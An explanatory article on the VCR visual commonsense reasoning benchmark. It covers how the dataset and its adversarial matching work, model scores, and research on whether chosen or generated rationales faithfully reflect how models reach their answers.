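# Answers and Rationales in Visual Commonsense Reasoning: Consistency, Separate Training and Faithfulness

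## What is visual commonsense reasoning, and why is it split into two tasks?

Visual commonsense reasoning tests whether a computer system can work out what is going on in a picture, beyond naming the things in it. The system gets a film still and a question about it, chooses an answer from four options, and then chooses a reason for that answer, called a rationale, from four more. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2019) proposed the task and published its dataset in *From Recognition to Cognition*. Both the task and the dataset are called VCR.

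Researchers usually train one model to choose answers and another to choose rationales, and they give the rationale model the correct answer as part of its input. This makes a system easy to score, but it's then hard to tell whether the rationale is related to how the system arrived at its answer.

### A worked example

One example in Zellers and colleagues' paper comes from a film about a bank robbery. The question is "Why is [person1] pointing a gun at [person2]?" Each tag in square brackets refers to a person in the picture. The answers below are paraphrased, and the percentages are the probabilities that R2C, the model introduced in the same paper, gave to each one.

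| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| a) Person 1 wants person 2 dead | 1% |
| b) Persons 1 and 3 are bank robbers and person 2 manages the bank (correct) | 71% |
| c) Person 2 did something that upset person 1 | 18% |
| d) Person 2 is the daughter of person 1, who is protecting her | 8% |

The second half of the item asks why answer b is right.

| Rationale | Probability |
|---|---|
| a) Person 1 is chasing persons 1 and 3, who have just robbed a bank | 33% |
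| b) Robbers sometimes raise a gun so that everyone pays attention | 5% |
| c) There is something like a bank vault behind them, and person 3 is waiting for someone to open it (correct) | 49% |
| d) Barred windows and a counter are typical of a bank | 11% |

R2C gets full marks here. Only its top option counts, so 49% confidence scores the same as 98% would. All four rationales have something to do with banks or robbers, but according to the paper, only c makes sense. That seems a little strong to me, because option d is a fair reason for thinking the room is a bank, though it leaves out the robbery. Option a is plainly wrong because it has someone chasing himself, and it is there because of how the dataset was made.

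### How the dataset came about

VCR contains about 290,000 questions on 110,000 stills from more than 2,000 films. The stills come from two collections of clips, the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge and the MovieClips channel on YouTube. Zellers and colleagues ran an object detector over the frames and trained a filter to remove dull ones, such as a close-up of a syringe.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote the text. Each worker saw a still with its people and objects numbered, along with a caption or description of the clip, and wrote one to three questions, each with an answer and a rationale. Workers earned 22 cents for each set of question, answer and rationale. The interface required at least four words for a question, three for an answer and five for a rationale. Workers also had to rate how likely their answers were, because some had started to write detailed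 stories only loosely connected to the picture. They had to pass a qualification exam before starting, and reviewers later gave detailed feedback on about one task in fifty. In the finished dataset, answers average 7.5 words and rationales 16, and about 38% of the questions ask why or how.

The numbers that workers typed became tags such as [person1] or [dog1], each linked to a box and an outline in the image. With these tags, writers don't need clumsy descriptions such as "the man on the left in the white shirt", and the model doesn't have to identify which person a sentence refers to.

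The gold answer or gold rationale is the option that the dataset marks as correct. A gold rationale is one person's reason for an answer that the same person had just written, sometimes with the help of a caption that models are not given. It is a reasonable standard for whether a reason convinces people, but it contains no information about how a model reached its answer, which is what faithfulness concerns.

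### Adversarial matching

Zellers and colleagues took the wrong options for each question from the correct options of other questions, instead of having the workers write them. They call this procedure adversarial matching, and they ran it once for answers and once for rationales. For rationales, the query is the question together with its correct answer. People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to leave traces that a model can learn instead of the task. In earlier datasets, the false endings to stories tended to be shorter than the true ones, and writers who had to contradict a sentence often just added the word "nobody". Writing six wrong options per question by hand would also have been expensive.

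Take a query $q_i$ with its correct response $r_i$, and a candidate $r_j$ that somebody wrote for a different picture.

1. A program swaps the tags in $r_j$ for tags of people and objects in the new picture, partly at random. The authors concede that this sometimes produces nonsense, and their own example is "person1 is kissing person1". The robber who chases himself looks like another case.
2. BERT, a language model from Google, estimates the probability $P_{rel}(q_i, r_j)$ that the candidate is a fitting response to the query. To train it for this, the authors showed it a query with its real response a quarter of the time and with a random response otherwise.
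3. A second language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, estimates the probability $P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)$ that the candidate means the same as the correct response. Implication in either direction is enough.
4. The two estimates combine into a weight:

$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\big(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)\big)$$

5. An algorithm pairs every query with one response from elsewhere, using each response once, so that the sum of the weights is as large as possible. This is maximum-weight bipartite matching. Two more rounds supply the second and third wrong options. In those rounds the similarity term compares a candidate with every response the query already has, so that the wrong options also differ from one another.

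The first term of the weight favours candidates that sound right for the question, which makes the item hard for a machine. The second penalises candidates that might be right, which keeps the item fair for people. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Zellers and colleagues tested several values of λ on crowd workers and chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where people still got roughly 90% right. The exponential of the weight is $P_{rel} \times (1 - P_{sim})^{\lambda}$, so a 90% chance that a candidate means the same as the correct response lowers this product by about 21% for answers but only about 2% for rationales. The matching therefore chose wrong rationales almost entirely for how relevant they sounded.

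Matching also took place only within groups of about 3,000 examples, sorted by the gender of the pronouns in the response. Otherwise, a "she" in an option about a man would have revealed that the option was wrong.

Matching is run three times, so every correct answer appears four times in the dataset, once as the right answer to its own question and three times as a wrong answer to other questions. Any answer therefore has a 25% chance of being right, regardless of its wording. A model gains nothing by learning what correct answers generally sound like or by always choosing the blandest option. When BERT was given only the options, its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of chance on both tasks. Adversarial matching does not rule out patterns that link an option to the wording of the question.

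### Three scores

VCR has three scores, all of them percentages of items that a system gets right.

- **Q→A** (answering): given the image and the question, choose the answer from four options. Random guessing gets 25%.
- **QA→R** (justification): given the image, the question and the gold answer, choose the rationale from four options. Random guessing again gets 25%.
- **Q→AR** (the joint score): an item counts only if both choices are right. Random guessing gets a quarter of a quarter, or 6.25%.

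Zellers and colleagues wanted systems that are right "for the right reasons". They tested for this with multiple choice, rather than the more natural method of having a system write out its reasons, because nobody could score free text reliably. The automatic measures of the time often gave higher scores to wrong sentences written by a machine than to correct sentences written by a person. With four fixed options, a system's explanations can be scored by counting how often it picks the right one.

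The division into two subtasks is also convenient. Both subtasks pair a query with four responses, so one model design can handle both. Separate scores also show where a system fails. On the validation set, which researchers use to compare models during development, an older question-answering system called Bottom-Up Top-Down scored 42.8% on answers and 25.1% on rationales. Random guessing would score 25%, so the system had learned something about choosing answers but little or nothing about justifying them. Its joint score of 10.7% would not have shown this difference on its own.

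Some later papers criticize the multiple-choice format. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for systems that handle images and text, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) argue that writing a rationale is far harder and more realistic than picking one from a list. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025) similarly objects that earlier work treats VCR purely as classification, which limits its use outside the benchmark. Both points seem right, but the rationales a system writes can be just as disconnected from its answers as the ones it picks. That problem comes from a different feature of the design.

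### The rationale model starts from the gold answer

As Zellers and colleagues describe the task, a system first chooses an answer and goes on to the four rationales only if that answer is right. In practice, the rationale model receives the correct answer whatever the answering model chose. This doesn't affect the joint score, because an item with a wrong answer gets no credit whichever rationale is chosen. It also simplifies training, because the rationale model can be trained without waiting for the answering model.

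This setup loses any explanation of the answer that the system itself picked. In another item from the paper, the question is why [person3] cannot go into the house with [person1] and [person2], and the gold answer is that she has a dog with her. R2C gave this answer 14% and preferred, at 45%, the answer that she needs the light. It then had to choose a rationale for the dog answer. It never had to justify its own answer, and none of the four rationales mentions the light.

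When the answering model is right, its choice is the gold answer, so the rationale is for the answer the system gave. But the rationale model always receives the gold answer from the dataset, so it would choose the same rationale even if the answering model had picked a different answer.

The *VCR Leaderboard*, the official table of test results, requires a system to predict the answer before it sees the rationales, because the rationales fit the correct answer so closely that they reveal it. To enforce this, the organisers require entrants to submit rationale predictions for each of the four possible answers. The organisers therefore have a record of which rationale each system would have picked for its own wrong answers. None of the three scores uses these predictions, and they can't be checked against reference rationales because the workers wrote rationales only for correct answers.

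### R2C, the first model

Recognition to Cognition Networks (R2C) takes the four responses one at a time and gives each a logit, a raw score for how well the response fits the query and the image. A logit can be any real number. R2C computes it in three stages.

*Grounding* connects words to the picture. Each word is represented by two lists of numbers joined together. One comes from BERT and represents the word's meaning in the sentence, and the other describes a part of the image. For a tag such as [person1], that part is the region containing the person, and for an ordinary word it is the whole image. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, then runs over the query and over the response.

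*Contextualisation* relates the response to the query and to the objects in the image. It does so by attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. For word $i$ of the response, R2C computes a weight for every word $j$ of the query and then takes the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \text{softmax}(r_i W q_j), \qquad \hat{q}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, q_j$$

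Here $r_i$ and $q_j$ are the grounded words and $W$ is a learned matrix. If the response contains "he", the attention can give a large weight to the person in the question whom "he" refers to. A second attention step weights the objects in the same way, including ones that neither the question nor the response explicitly mentions.

The last stage, *reasoning*, is another LSTM. It processes the response again, together with the attended query and objects, and a small network turns the result into the logit.

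Softmax, which already appears in the attention formula, turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For four logits $z_1$ to $z_4$, the probability of option $k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. The percentages in the bank robbery example come from this formula. Training then lowers the cross-entropy. For a single item, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the gold option. In the robbery example, the 71% for the right answer corresponds to a cross-entropy of 0.34, and the 49% for the right rationale to 0.71. Because the loss depends only on the gold option's probability, a model can lower it equally well by understanding the scene or by spotting a pattern in the wording.

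Zellers and colleagues trained this network separately for answering and for justification. The two models have the same design, but neither is trained on the other's errors, and the training doesn't reward them for attending to the same people or objects. Their scores on the test set were as follows:

| | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
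| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

R2C chose the right rationale for 67.6% of the questions it answered correctly (44.0 divided by 65.1). For the questions it answered wrongly, it still chose the right rationale for the gold answer about 66.8% of the time. Whether R2C answered a question correctly was therefore almost unrelated to whether it chose the right rationale. One might have expected at least a modest link, if only because some pictures are harder to make out than others.

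For the human scores, five crowd workers answered 200 test questions, a different five chose the rationales, and a majority vote decided each response. So the people in this comparison did not explain their own answers either. With only 200 questions, the joint score of 85% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points.

### Scores since 2018

Later systems soon outperformed R2C. The leaderboard lists the following test results for some of them. An ensemble combines several models' predictions by voting or averaging.

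| Date of entry | System | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| July 2019 | ViLBERT | 73.3 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| September 2019 | UNITER-large | 77.3 | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| June 2020 | ERNIE-ViL-large (ensemble of 15) | 81.6 | 86.1 | 70.5 |
| November 2022 | HunYuan_vcr | 85.8 | 88.0 | 75.6 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, shown four examples | 73.5 | 75.4 | 56.2 |
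| September 2023 | GPT4RoI | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.6 |
| July 2024 | OV-Grounding | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 |

The gains of 2019 and 2020 came with models first trained on large collections of captioned images. The next jump came from attaching image regions to a large language model. *GPT4RoI* (2023), which used a 13-billion-parameter language model, beat the previous best joint score by six points and described the result as almost human-level. OV-Grounding, an anonymous entry of July 10, 2024, matched the human joint score. As of April 2026, it was still in first place, and there were no newer entries.

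OV-Grounding shows the same pattern as R2C, with much higher scores. It picked the right rationale for 93.0% of the items it answered correctly and, by the same arithmetic, for about 91% of those it got wrong. The gap is slightly wider than R2C's, but the system can hardly be deriving its answers from its rationales, or the reverse, when it picks the right rationale almost as often after a wrong answer as after a correct one.

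Papers since then mostly report results on the validation set, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the leaderboard. In January 2025 *Omni-RGPT*, a model for regions of images and videos, reached 88.5, 90.1 and 79.9 on the three scores after further training on VCR. *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) reported 89.2, 89.8 and 79.8 for VaCo-13B, which was not fine-tuned on VCR alone. The large models therefore have little room left to improve on VCR.

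Much of the work on tying answers to rationales uses smaller models built specially for VCR. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) compares five of them, with joint validation scores ranging from 43.1% for R2C to 53.3% for MSGT. Models of this kind start some 25 points below a large vision-language model, so any improvement from a new training method has to be judged with that gap in mind.

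To encourage reasoning and prevent shortcuts, *MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) removed the gold answer from the rationale task, so that a model had to choose a rationale from the question and image alone. With no added knowledge and at most a few examples in the prompt, two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 65.3% and 72.1%, and InternVL3 scored 73.8%. Removing the answer stops a model from matching rationales to it, but a model that chooses a rationale without first committing to an answer has no answer of its own to explain.

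## When is a rationale consistent with an answer, and when is it faithful to it?

A rationale can be good in several ways, and the VCR scores capture only one of them. Papers on the subject often run together the following five properties:

- A rationale is *correct* if it is the gold rationale.
- It is *plausible* if people find it convincing as a reason for the answer the system gave.
- It *supports the answer* if, supposing it were true, it would be a reason to accept that answer and not just a repetition of it.
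- It rests on *the same evidence* if the parts of the picture that influenced the choice of answer also influenced the choice of rationale.
- It is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the system to its answer.

An invented example makes consistency and faithfulness easier to tell apart. In a still of a restaurant, [person2] sits alone at a table for two and looks at a watch, while [person1] hurries in through the door. The question is why [person2] looks annoyed. The gold answer is that [person1] is late for dinner, and the gold rationale is that [person2] is checking the time next to an empty chair. Here are seven things a system could do with this item.

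| What happens | Correct | Plausible | Supports the answer | Same evidence | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model picks "late" because the word often goes with "annoyed" in the training text. A separate model studies the picture and picks the gold rationale. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The answering model uses the watch and the chair but answers that the food is cold. The rationale model receives the gold answer, uses the same two objects and picks the gold rationale. | yes | no | no | yes | no |
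| The system answers "late" because of the watch, then writes that [person2] is plainly tired of waiting for [person1]. | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| The system answers "late" because people with expensive watches were usually waiting for someone in its training pictures. It picks the gold rationale, again because of the watch. | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The system answers "late" because its training pictures of late arrivals often had red tablecloths, and writes that the tablecloth is red. | no | no | no | yes | yes |
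| The system mistakes a coat stand for a waiter, answers that the waiter brought the wrong dish, and writes that the waiter is taking it away. | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The answering model picks "late" because [person2] is checking the time next to an empty chair. The rationale model ignores the picture and picks the gold rationale because "time" often goes with "late". | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

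None of the five properties guarantees any of the others. For any two columns, some row has a yes in one and a no in the other, and another row has the reverse.

Researchers may call an answer and a rationale consistent when both are gold options, when the rationale supports the answer, or when both rest on the same evidence. The system that relies on expensive watches is consistent in all three senses, but its rationale is unfaithful because the system did not use [person2] checking the time to choose its answer.

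Mismatches also occur in real systems. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) show two examples from R2C in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*. R2C picked the right answer and a wrong rationale for one item, and a wrong answer and the gold rationale for the other.

### What plausible rationales can hide

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), centers on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for a reason that had no effect on it.

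Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality, because people who already knew how a model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They also rule out gold labels, because these reflect what the model should have done, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would describe the model's mistake. QA→R compares every choice with a gold label, so by this standard it can't measure faithfulness.

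A model can write plausible rationales for VCR answers without any information about the picture. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write rationales for gold answers. One version received only the question and the answer. Three crowd workers judged each of 244 rationales. They accepted this version's rationales 53% of the time when they looked at the picture and 71% of the time when they ignored it. For rationales written by people, the figures were 87% and 91%. The best version with visual information reached 61% when workers looked at the picture, only eight points more than the text-only version.

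Raters also score rationales higher when they give the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, using two text-only datasets with human explanations: CoS-E, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A rationale *leaks* if an observer can guess the system's output from the rationale alone. Using a language model as the observer, they estimated that about 85% of human rationales leaked on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. Crowd workers then rated rationales on a five-point scale, and the strongest predictor of a rating was whether the rationale leaked. Leaking is not a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious, but a rationale that only restates the answer also leaks.

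Hase and colleagues therefore proposed a score that corrects for leaking. It measures how much a rationale helps the observer predict what the system will answer:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i,\hat{e}_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $\hat{y}_i$ the system's output and $\hat{e}_i$ its rationale. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the observer correctly predicts the output from the inputs after the bar, and 0 otherwise. The label $k_i$ is 1 for rationales that leak and 0 for the rest, and $n_k$ is the number of rationales in each group. Suppose 85 of 100 rationales leak, and seeing the rationale raises the observer's accuracy by 20 points in that group but lowers it by 20 points in the other. The average gain across all 100 is 14 points, but the LAS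 score is zero.

LAS comes closer to measuring faithfulness than QA→R does, because the observer has to predict the system's own answer, whether or not it is correct. But a system can still score well by choosing an answer for one reason and then generating a different reason that points to it.

### The argument against separate training

The complaint about VCR's two-model design is as old as the published dataset. Ayyubi, Tanjim and Kriegman (2019), in *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, objected that giving the rationale model the correct answer presupposes an answering model that never errs. They also objected that answering and justification become two independent question-answering tasks. Spelled out with faithfulness in mind, the argument runs like this:

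1. A faithful rationale must depend on the process that produced the answer.
2. A separately trained rationale model has no access to that process, and it receives the gold answer.
3. So its rationale can be faithful only by accident.

Requiring dependence is too strong for a single rationale but seems right for a method of producing rationales. In the last row of the table, the rationale model doesn't use the picture and still gives the true cause of the answer, but being right once by chance is no reason to trust its next rationale. The VCR rationale model would pick the same rationales even if the answering model were replaced with a program that guesses at random, and the same rationales can't describe both the old model's reasoning and random guessing.

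Jacovi and Goldberg find a similar assumption behind many existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, models with different answers reason differently, and a method that explains them identically must be wrong about at least one. The other half of the assumption, that models with the same answers reason in the same way, is harder to accept for VCR. A model that matches words and a model that uses the picture could give the same answers on a whole test set, even if their answers would differ on some other picture.

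The claim about access is true of the standard VCR setup, where, as Li and colleagues point out, the two models share no parameters. The rationale model depends heavily on the answer it receives, but that is the gold answer rather than the one the system gave. In one experiment, Ayyubi and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a random one a quarter of the time, and accuracy on rationales fell from R2C's 67.2% to 56.4%. If the model still got 67.2% of the other items right, it scored about 24% on those with a random answer, which is no better than chance.

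An explainer trained separately can still have access to information from inside the answering model. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, first trained an answering model on ordinary questions about images and froze it. They then trained a second model to write explanations, giving it the image features that the answering model attended to and one of that model's predicted answers.

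Wu and Mooney also filtered the human explanations used for training. They used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each object in the picture contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and dropped explanations for which the two patterns disagreed. By the end of training, about 30% of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects the answer was based on. Either people had given reasons that differed from what the model's answer was based on, or the explainer had not learned to connect their words with the right objects.

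The filtering raised the average agreement between the two patterns from 0.38 to 0.45, where 1 means a perfect match. When the training also rewarded agreement directly, the figure reached 0.56. This last gain is partly expected, since the training optimized the same measure used to report it. But a separate check with LIME, which hides objects at random and records how the answer changes, ranked the three versions in the same order. An explainer that starts only after the answering model is finished can therefore still depend on it. The problem in VCR is that the explainer lacks access to the answering model, and separate training is only one possible cause.

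### Could both models learn the same evidence?

Agreement between the two VCR models may have a common cause rather than being an accident, because both learn from the same pictures and have the same design. If watches and empty chairs are the best clues to lateness, both models may independently learn to use them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Agree on Vision Attention for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, compared which objects the two models attend to. Each model spreads a total weight of 1 over the objects in the picture. The researchers multiplied the two models' weights for each object and added up the products. For separately trained models, the sum was mostly below 0.2.

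The measure gives a low score even to two models with identical attention if that attention is spread over several objects. Two models that spread their attention evenly over the same ten objects score 0.1. Two that both give the same three objects weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 score only 0.38. A score of 1 requires both models to put all their weight on the same object. Low scores may therefore partly reflect spread-out attention rather than disagreement. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights show what a model relies on.

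In one example, the baseline model attended to lamps, neglected the people who mattered, and got the answer wrong, but the rationale model still picked the gold rationale. This suggests that the two models do not rely on the same clues. R2C's scores also suggest this, because it chose the right rationale almost equally often after right and wrong answers. If both models relied on the same clues, we would expect them to fail together more often, at least on pictures where the clues are hard to see.

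Some overlap between the two models is still likely, so "only by accident" is too strong. A more defensible conclusion is that the rationale is faithful where the two models happen to have learned the same reasons. Training doesn't reward this agreement, and VCR scores don't measure it. Relying on the same evidence wouldn't be enough to make the rationale faithful, as the expensive watch example shows.

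### When the rationale comes first

Some systems produce the rationale before the answer. One part writes or selects a rationale, and another part derives the answer from that rationale alone. The answer therefore depends on the rationale, even if researchers train the two parts separately. Such systems have other problems, but they show that faithfulness does not require joint training.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examine systems whose rationales are words selected from a text. In their example, a film reviewer finds a movie about Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it's so short. Suppose the part of the system that selects words has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and also to imitate the reasons that people give. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only the word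 "disappointed" to the part that predicts the answer, which then outputs "negative". That output depends on "disappointed", but the selecting part had already settled on the answer because of "Iran". In the restaurant example, a system could similarly choose "late" because of the tablecloth and then write that [person2] is checking the time.

The rationale can also encode the answer, for instance in the positions of the selected words. To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. This shows that the positions contained information about the decision, but doesn't prove that the systems used them as a code.

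They propose a different order, in which the system first answers from the full text, then selects some words, and finally checks that the same predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the selected words support the answer, but not that they include everything that influenced it. In the film review, "disappointed" might well pass the check while "Iran" is left out.

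For written rationales, answering from the rationale alone also costs accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained models based on T5, a language model from Google, on CoS-E and e-SNLI. One model had to choose the answer from a rationale without seeing the question. Its accuracy depended on who or what had written the rationale:

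| Source of the rationale | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.8% | 68.6% | 97.7% |
| One model that produces answer and rationale together | 62.0% | 53.2% | 90.5% |
| A separate model trained only to write rationales | 53.5% | 45.5% | 89.1% |

Even human rationales were often not enough on their own for a model to predict the right answer. Adding the question raised accuracy to 90.4% on CoS-E 1.0 and 80.8% on version 1.11. It raised accuracy on e-SNLI by only one point, probably because annotators had been asked for self-contained explanations. VCR rationales are probably closer to CoS-E's, since "[person2] is checking the time" explains little to someone who doesn't know the question. These figures measure how well a rationale indicates the right answer, so they are evidence against the usefulness of such systems, not their faithfulness.

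A system can also depend on its rationales when the rationales contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested an e-SNLI model that writes an explanation and then uses a separately trained network to predict the label from the explanation alone. They took an explanation the model had given and turned it into a contradictory one, for example by removing a "not". A second model, trained to work backwards from explanations to inputs, then proposed a new input that might produce the contradictory explanation. Finally, they ran the original model on the new input to see whether it did.

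In one case, the sentences were based on a picture of a man snowboarding in midair. Asked whether this implied that he was outside in the snow, the model answered yes, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." When the claim was only that he was outside, the model labelled it a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test items, Camburu and colleagues found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new inputs realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test items. They note that a contradiction does not show that either explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have reasoned badly in one of the two cases. Bad reasoning is a natural explanation here, since the model's label depended entirely on the explanation it generated.

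### Shared weights are not enough

Even if a single model produces both the answer and the rationale, which is the obvious remedy for the split in VCR, it can learn the two tasks side by side without using the same information for both. Wiegreffe and colleagues make this point about large joint models, and Hase and colleagues provide some evidence for it by comparing four designs, all built on T5. Hase and colleagues obtained the following LAS scores, where a negative score means that the rationales made the system's output harder to predict.

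| Design | CoS-E | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models: a rationale for each possible answer, then a choice among the answers | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Separate models: one rationale from the question alone, then the answer | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Shared weights: the rationale takes the model's own answer as input | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| Shared weights: answer and rationale each come from the question alone | −7.1 | −15.8 |
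| People's rationales | 14.7 | 4.3 |

The last of the four designs, which has shared weights but no direct path between the answer and the rationale, did worst on both datasets. The two designs with separate models have such a path, because the answering model reads the rationales. The differences between the top scores are less certain, since the e-SNLI scores of 6.7 and 4.3 each have a margin of error of more than four points.

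Wiegreffe and colleagues developed two tests of whether a joint model's answers and rationales are connected. The first adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input. If the same mechanism produces both outputs, they should degrade at about the same noise level. On CoS-E 1.0, both were robust up to a noise variance of 15 and degraded sharply at 20. At a variance of 20, the rationale for a question about eating hamburgers with friends became "a hamburger is a hamburger".

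The second test estimates which input words matter most for the answer, hides the top 10, 20 or 30% of them, retrains the model and measures how much worse the rationales get. It then repeats the process with the words that matter most for the rationale and measures how much worse the answers get. In both directions, hiding the important words did more damage than hiding random words. The joint model passed both tests on all three datasets.

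The paper treats these results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test looks especially lenient, because two unrelated models might also fail at a similar level once the input becomes unreadable. The test with hidden words is more specific, but two separate models could also pass it if they had learned to rely on the same words. A more demanding test changes something the answer depends on and checks whether the rationale changes accordingly.

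## Can a model pick the right rationale without the question or the image?

A simpler test is to remove part of the input and see how far accuracy falls. Researchers have tried this on VCR models, removing the picture, the question, the whole query and most of the words in the options. Removing the picture hurts rationale models less than answering models, and removing the question hardly affects rationale models that are given the gold answer. It is less clear how much of this is a fault in the models.

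### Without the picture

Zellers and colleagues ran the first of these tests in *From Recognition to Cognition*. As before, the query for a rationale includes the gold answer. The scores are for the validation set.

| What the model receives | Model | Q→A | QA→R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, query and options | R2C | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Query and options | R2C | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| Query and options | BERT | 53.8 | 64.1 |
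| Picture and options | R2C | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| Options only | BERT | 27.6 | 26.3 |

Without its visual features, R2C lost 10.7 points on answers but only 4.0 on rationales. With them, it scored 42.2 points above random guessing on rationales, and it kept about 91% of that margin when they were removed, compared with about 72% of its margin on answers. BERT, which reads only text, did slightly better on both tasks than this version of R2C without vision.

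These scores measure how well a model can do without the image. A model that has the image may still use it, even on items it could get right from the text alone. But a QA→R score of 67% is weak evidence that a model used the image to choose rationales when a model without the image scores 64%.

Models can still exploit shortcuts when they are scored jointly on the answer and rationale (Q→AR). Without any pictures, BERT's joint score was 34.8%, more than five times chance. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj conclude from the low score for random guessing on Q→AR that exploiting shortcuts is "extremely unlikely", but that low score only shows that lucky guesses are unlikely. Shortcuts lead to the right choice far more often than the one time in four expected from guessing.

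How much the image adds also depends on the model. *Fusion of Detected Objects in Text for Visual Question Answering* (Alberti, Ling and colleagues, 2019) introduced B2T2, a version of BERT that adds the visual features of a tagged person or object to the tag itself. The paper's text-only model scored 59.5% on answers and 65.6% on rationales, and B2T2 scored 71.9% and 76.0%. The gain on rationales is about ten points, compared with four for R2C, but the two gains aren't directly comparable because B2T2 had also trained on about three million captioned images.

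The Dual Encoder, a third model from the same paper, represents the whole image as a single vector and ignores which person a tag refers to. It gained 7.3 points over the text-only model on answers but only 2.1 on rationales. B2T2's advantage may therefore come from its more detailed visual information about people and objects. But B2T2 also attaches the same visual features to a person in both the query and the options, which makes it easy to match mentions of the same person. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, raise this concern about R2C, which attaches image regions to tags in a similar way. Some of B2T2's apparent gain from vision could come from this easier matching.

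Newer vision-language models also get some questions right without the picture, although the evidence comes from other tests. Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, gave 15 open models multiple-choice questions about diagrams and replaced the diagrams with blank images. Some models did about as well without the diagrams as with them on questions about recognising parts of a diagram. One of these models was asked which colour represented the television channel ITV4 in a missing graph. It correctly chose teal, reasoning that the colour was probably distinct from those of the other channels. Larger models tended to depend less on such guesses.

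*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar test of three more recent models. Without images, some task scores barely changed, while others fell by up to 60 points. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice counting task with a fixed layout. But an unchanged score doesn't always indicate a shortcut, since on one of the tasks where scores barely changed, all three models scored zero both with and without images.

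### Where the clue is

BERT did little better than chance when it saw only the options, but it chose the right rationale 64.1% of the time when it also saw the query. It must therefore have relied mostly on how well each option matched the query. In four earlier datasets of questions about videos, where people had written most of the wrong answers, BERT scored between 33.8% and 45.8% from the options alone, against a chance level of 20%. Adversarial matching, which reuses each correct response as a wrong option elsewhere, removed most of the clues in the options themselves.

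Reusing answers may not have removed all of the bias. In *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the language model RoBERTa on the answer options alone. It scored 51.8%, far above BERT's 27.6%, probably because it received all four options together and could pick the odd one out. Reusing answers ensures that no answer is more likely to be right when considered by itself, but the correct one can still differ noticeably from the other options. Wrong answers to the same question scored 0.36 for similarity in meaning with one another and 0.31 with the correct answer.

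Zellers and colleagues attribute the strong performance of text-only models on rationales to adversarial matching, which penalises wrong options that resemble the correct one. The four rationales therefore differ a great deal in meaning, and some will justify the answer better than others, even to a reader who can't see the picture.

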